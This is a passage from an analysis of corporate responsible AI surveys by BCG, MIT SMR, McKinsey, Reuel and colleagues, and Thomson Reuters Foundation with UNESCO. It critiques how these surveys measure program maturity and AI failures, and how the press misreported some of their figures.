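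BCG does not publish the percentages behind the claim. If the survey asked only whether a company had experienced a failure, the result describes the share of companies with at least one failure, not the number of failures. The difference between Leaders and other companies could also be due to chance. For example, if 100 Leaders and 300 other companies had mature AI, and 30% of the others reported a failure, a 30% reduction would put the Leaders at 21%. Chance could produce a nine-point gap in random samples of that size.

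Detection is a more serious problem. A failure is recorded only if someone at the company notices it and the executive who answers the survey knows about it. A good RAI program makes both more likely. The table shows two invented cases, with 100 companies per group, that would each produce the published result.

| | Mature AI alone | Mature AI and a leading RAI program |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** companies with a failure | 60 | 30 |
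| Share of these whose executive knows | 50% | 70% |
| Companies reporting a failure | 30 | 21 |
| **Case 2:** companies with a failure | 60 | 60 |
| Share of these whose executive knows | 50% | 35% |
| Companies reporting a failure | 30 | 21 |

In the first case, a leading program halves the number of companies with a failure, but the survey shows a reduction of only 30% because companies with such a program are better at noticing failures. In the second, the program doesn't change how many companies have a failure, but fewer executives report one because program staff fix problems before senior managers hear about them. These fixes may still spare customers some harm, but that is a different benefit from having fewer failures.

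Mills and colleagues write that failures at companies that put RAI first tend to be detected sooner and do much less damage. This makes the first case somewhat more likely, although early detection would also allow staff to deal with a problem quietly. An executive who championed the RAI program may also be reluctant to admit that a system failed.

Public records of AI failures do not depend on what executives know or admit, but they are incomplete. BCG noted in 2026 that the AI Incident Database, which tracks harms and near harms linked to AI, recorded 51% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024. The database includes only publicized cases, as BCG acknowledged, so a company that kept its failures quiet would appear to have none.

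## How the report was received and what later surveys found

### Press coverage

Trade publications mostly repeated what MIT SMR and BCG had said about the survey. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, opened its article with BCG's press release, almost word for word. CIO Dive and VentureBeat wrote their own articles with comments from Mills, but neither quoted anyone outside BCG. Mills told CIO Dive that responsible AI (RAI) means systems that fit a company's own values and still deliver business impact. The report's definition is more demanding because it requires AI to serve individuals and society, whatever the company's values are.

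VentureBeat changed two of the findings by reporting them as shares of subgroups. It wrote that of the 84% of respondents who wanted RAI to be a top management priority, 56% said it already was, and 25% of those had a fully mature program. That would mean that only 47% of all respondents already treated RAI as a top priority and 12% had a fully mature program. Stackpole gives all three figures as shares of the whole sample, and MIT Sloan Management Review's April article also gave its figure for the priority question as a share of all respondents.

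The second change is to the 19% figure. Mills and colleagues reported that 19% of the companies that called AI a top strategic priority had a fully implemented RAI program. VentureBeat reported it as 19% of the companies that called *responsible* AI a top strategic priority. This turns a finding about companies that pursue AI without governing it into one about companies that claim to care about RAI but have not built a program. VentureBeat still concluded that RAI lags behind strategic AI priorities, which follows only from the original finding.

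Accounts also differ on what the three-year figure measures. Stackpole writes that companies take three years on average to begin seeing business benefits from RAI, but Mills told VentureBeat that they take three years on average "to fully mature responsible AI". Both could be true if benefits arrive only once a program is complete, or if two questions happened to produce the same average. The difference matters to a company planning its budget, because after three years it could expect either a finished program or only its first returns. Neither account explains how the researchers calculated the average. If they included only companies that had already reached that point, the real wait is probably longer, because the slowest companies would be missing.

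### Use by researchers

*Responsible AI in the Global Context*, an academic paper by Reuel, Connolly and colleagues for a 2025 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, also cites the survey, stating that 52% of companies "engage in some level of RAI". The paper takes the figure from Stackpole's summary, which it lists under the names of MIT SMR and BCG, and so uses her looser wording rather than BCG's. It uses the figure to illustrate the growing importance of RAI, although one survey cannot show growth. None of the paper's own results depends on the figure.

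Published criticism of the survey's method appears to be scarce. Reuel and colleagues criticize many RAI questionnaires for lacking transparent methods, leaving terms undefined and scoring unclearly. They do not name the MIT SMR and BCG survey, but the criticism of scoring fits it, because the publishers' public pages do not list the questions behind the 2022 Leader category. The most direct evidence against trusting executives' overall ratings is still BCG's own 2021 survey, which found that more than half of respondents overestimated their program.

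### The 2023 survey

MIT SMR and BCG repeated the survey in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made generative AI widely available. They published the results in *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate* (2023). The sample was 1,240 respondents in 87 countries, again from organizations with at least $100 million in revenue.

BCG reported that Leaders had risen from 16% to 29% of the sample. According to a footnote, the samples behind the maturity index differed because the researchers surveyed different individuals each year. A 13-point rise is too large to be chance in random samples of this size, but a different mix of companies could produce it. The threshold for being a Leader can also change, because a company only has to rank high among that year's respondents. And if programs take three years to mature, the share of mature programs should not nearly double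 in one year.

Most of the 2023 report concerned AI tools that companies buy from others. Of the organizations surveyed, 53% had no AI of their own and relied entirely on such tools. Bought tools accounted for 55% of all reported AI failures, but that does not show that they fail more often, because companies may use more of them.

The results on failures suggest that surveys partly measure how hard companies look for them. Organizations that used seven methods to evaluate third-party tools were more than twice as likely to uncover failures as those that used three (51% against 24%). BCG also reported that organizations subject to general rules affecting their AI detected fewer failures than others (32% against 38%). It presented this as a point in favor of regulation, but the lower number could equally reflect weaker checks.

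### The 2025 survey and the trend since 2022

The next survey, completed in 2025, had 1,221 respondents from 70 countries. In a 2026 article, BCG reported that 85% were implementing RAI, compared with the 52% that had a program in 2022. It wrote that the share with "fully mature frameworks" rose only slightly over the same period, from 16% to 25%. BCG concluded that many companies were adopting RAI superficially.

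The article omits the 29% from 2023. It is also unclear from the article whether the new 25% is the share of Leaders or the share of respondents who rated their own program fully mature. The 2022 survey measured both, so the trend can be read in two ways.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the 2025 figure is the Leader share | 16% | 29% | 25% |
| If the 2025 figure is a self-rating | 25% | No figure given | 25% |

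The first reading is more likely, because BCG compares the new figure with the 16% Leader share. In that case, the whole increase came before the 2023 survey, and the share has since fallen by four points, slightly more than chance would explain in random samples. On the second reading, nothing changed between 2022 and 2025, and BCG compared two different measures. The researchers may also have used a new measure in 2025, in which case the 25% can't be compared with either earlier figure.

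The choice affects BCG's argument that programs have become shallower. If every mature organization had a program, Leaders made up 31% of organizations with a program in 2022 and 29% of those implementing RAI in 2025, almost no change. With self-ratings, the share would have dropped from 48% to 29%. Only the second reading shows a clear loss of depth, and BCG's own comparison makes that reading less likely.

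The rise from 52% to 85% is also not a like-for-like comparison, because a company can be implementing RAI before it has what its executives would call a program.

The reported age of the programs raises another doubt. BCG writes that nearly a third of initiatives were less than a year old in 2025 and another 40% were between one and three years old, which leaves about a quarter of all respondents with an initiative older than three years. That is roughly half the share the 2022 survey implies, since 52% of respondents said that spring that they already had a program, and nearly all of those programs should have been about three years old or more by 2025. The 2025 sample may contain more companies that started late, or companies may have relaunched their programs after ChatGPT's release and counted from the relaunch. Some of the programs reported in 2022 may also have had little substance.

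Management attention to RAI is a better measure of change, though BCG does not compare it over time. In 2025, 70% of respondents said that RAI was a strategic priority or that senior leaders regularly discussed it at their meetings. MIT Sloan Management Review defined the top management agenda in almost exactly the same way in 2022, when the figure was 56%. The respondents differed, but the question seems to have stayed nearly the same, so management attention probably did increase.

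### How other organizations measured maturity

Reuel and colleagues cited the 2022 survey as background to their own survey. The consultancy McKinsey also measures responsible AI maturity, most recently in *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents the first results of another source, the AI Company Data Initiative.

| Study | Source of the data | Main result |
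|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 1,000 top executives, February to March 2024 | 9% at the highest level for organizational measures, 0.8% for operational ones |
| McKinsey | Staff with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organizations, December 2025 to January 2026 | Average score of 2.3, up from 2.0 |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Public documents of 2,972 companies, with additions from companies | 43.7% publish an AI strategy, 12.4% report a policy on human oversight |

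Like BCG's survey, two of these studies involved consultancies that could gain from finding that companies need help. Accenture funded the paper by Reuel and colleagues and employed four of its seven authors, and McKinsey advises companies on AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO have less to gain from such a finding.

#### Reuel and colleagues

Reuel and colleagues surveyed only executives who could see how their company made decisions about responsible AI, at companies with annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more. An outside firm recruited the executives through channels such as LinkedIn. The researchers published their scoring rules, so readers can check what "mature" means.

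Each company received two scores from 0 to 100. The organizational score covers areas such as governance, risk management, training and support from senior leaders. The operational score covers specific safeguards, such as correcting bias or having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The table shows how many companies reached each level.

| Level | Score | Organizational | Operational |
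|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 to 12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 87.5 to 100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

No company reached the highest level on both scores. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies may look better prepared than they are, because they have structures and policies they have not put into practice.

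Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Each organizational answer earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, which gives credit for partial progress, but an operational safeguard earns 100 points if it is fully in operation and 0 otherwise. A company halfway through everything would score about 50 for its organization and 0 for its operations, so the real difference is probably smaller than the published one.

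The operational score also depends on which risks an executive recognizes, since the researchers asked only about safeguards against risks that the respondent had called relevant. A company that named one risk and fully addressed it could outscore a company that named six and was still working on four. Companies that named more risks tended to score lower. Reuel and colleagues attribute this to the added difficulty of handling more risks, but executives who named more risks may also have been more candid or better informed.

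#### McKinsey

McKinsey's average of 2.3 comes from a four-level model. The previous edition, *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, used a scale from 0 to 4 and surveyed more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. It covered strategy, risk management, data and technology, and the operating model. In 2026 McKinsey replaced the operating model with governance and added a fifth area, controls on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own.

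The two averages are therefore not strictly comparable. Controls on agents were among the weakest areas in 2026, so adding them probably lowered the average. Companies may have improved by more than 0.3 points in the areas McKinsey had measured before. But the sample also shrank by about a third, and a different mix of companies could have moved the average either way.

#### The AI Company Data Initiative

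The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO collected companies' public documents, such as annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on AI, and had a language model use them to fill in a questionnaire for each company. The model could enter an answer only if a document clearly supported it. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could then correct or add to their entries.

*The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026) describes the study as an analysis of publicly available information, so most of the data evidently came from public documents. Fowler is the Foundation's director of responsible business.

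A missing answer in this dataset means that a company has not disclosed a practice, though it may still follow it. For example, only 2.7% of companies reported a formal registry of their AI models, but the true share is probably higher because few companies have a reason to publicize an internal record. Fowler misses this distinction when she writes that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments, since the report says that 72% do not *report* conducting any.

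The report also gives two figures for companies that follow a recognized framework for governing AI, 13% and 28.7%. The 13% is almost certainly right, because the report adds that nearly nine in ten companies have made no such commitment. The 28.7% also appears elsewhere in the report as the answer to a different question, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place.

### Policies and working controls

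Most of these studies found that companies adopt policies faster than they build the controls to carry them out. BCG reported in 2026 that companies were quick to introduce policies and training but often did little or no testing of their systems. In the data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 40% of companies reported that their board or a committee oversaw AI, but only 12.4% had a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems. Even among the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, fewer than three in ten reported such a policy.

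The World Benchmarking Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that assesses large companies, found the same pattern in a campaign by investors for ethical AI. Of the 76 companies the investors approached, 52 responded in some way. More companies published ethical principles, and some said the campaign had prompted or hastened this, but details of how they applied the principles "remain elusive". Disclosures may therefore be a poor measure of progress, since a company can publish principles to satisfy its investors without changing how it builds AI.

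Each study had a different bias toward finding such a gap. Policies are easier to publish than test results, Reuel and colleagues gave no credit for unfinished safeguards, and BCG recommends its own testing tools in the same article. But these biases are unrelated, so the gap is less likely to be purely a product of the methods.

McKinsey found close to the opposite of what Reuel and colleagues found. Technical and risk management capabilities were advancing while strategy and governance lagged, with only about 30% of organizations at level three or higher in those two areas. But McKinsey also reported that, for almost every type of risk, more organizations considered it relevant than were actively reducing it. Companies may have good data systems and technical staff and still leave known risks uncontrolled.

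### Why the results do not fit on one scale

Surveys differ widely on how common responsible AI (RAI) programs and AI failures are. BCG found that 85% of organizations were implementing RAI in 2025, while *Human by Design* (2026), a report by the British standards body BSI, found that 38% had an AI governance program. The differences are larger for failures. About 8% of organizations in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported an AI incident, nearly a quarter of respondents in the 2022 MIT SMR and BCG survey reported a failure, and BSI's figure for failures in the past year is 75%. McKinsey and BSI published in the same year, so growth in AI use cannot explain the gap between their figures, and they probably counted different things.

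Answers about skills also depend on the question. In 2022, 54% of respondents said a lack of expertise and talent held back their RAI work. In 2024, only about 20% of the executives surveyed by Reuel and colleagues said they had too few people with the relevant skills, except in human-centered design, where the figure was 32%. Two years later, nearly 60% of McKinsey's respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier. The shortage is unlikely to have nearly disappeared and then come back. The senior executives in the 2024 survey may have known less about the shortage than the specialists McKinsey asked, and a company can have enough experts while most of its staff lack training.

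A hypothetical insurer shows how far apart the ratings can be. It has a thorough RAI policy, a trained workforce and an ethics board. It has identified ten safeguards that its systems need; two are fully in operation, and it is still introducing the other eight. It has published only its AI strategy.

Reuel and colleagues could give this company 75 points for its organization, the second-highest level, and 20 for its operations, the second-lowest. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO would record a strategy but no evidence of a policy or an ethics board, unless the company accepted the invitation to add them. In the MIT SMR and BCG survey, the company might be a Leader one year and a Non-Leader the next, even if it changed nothing, because the result depends on which other companies answer.
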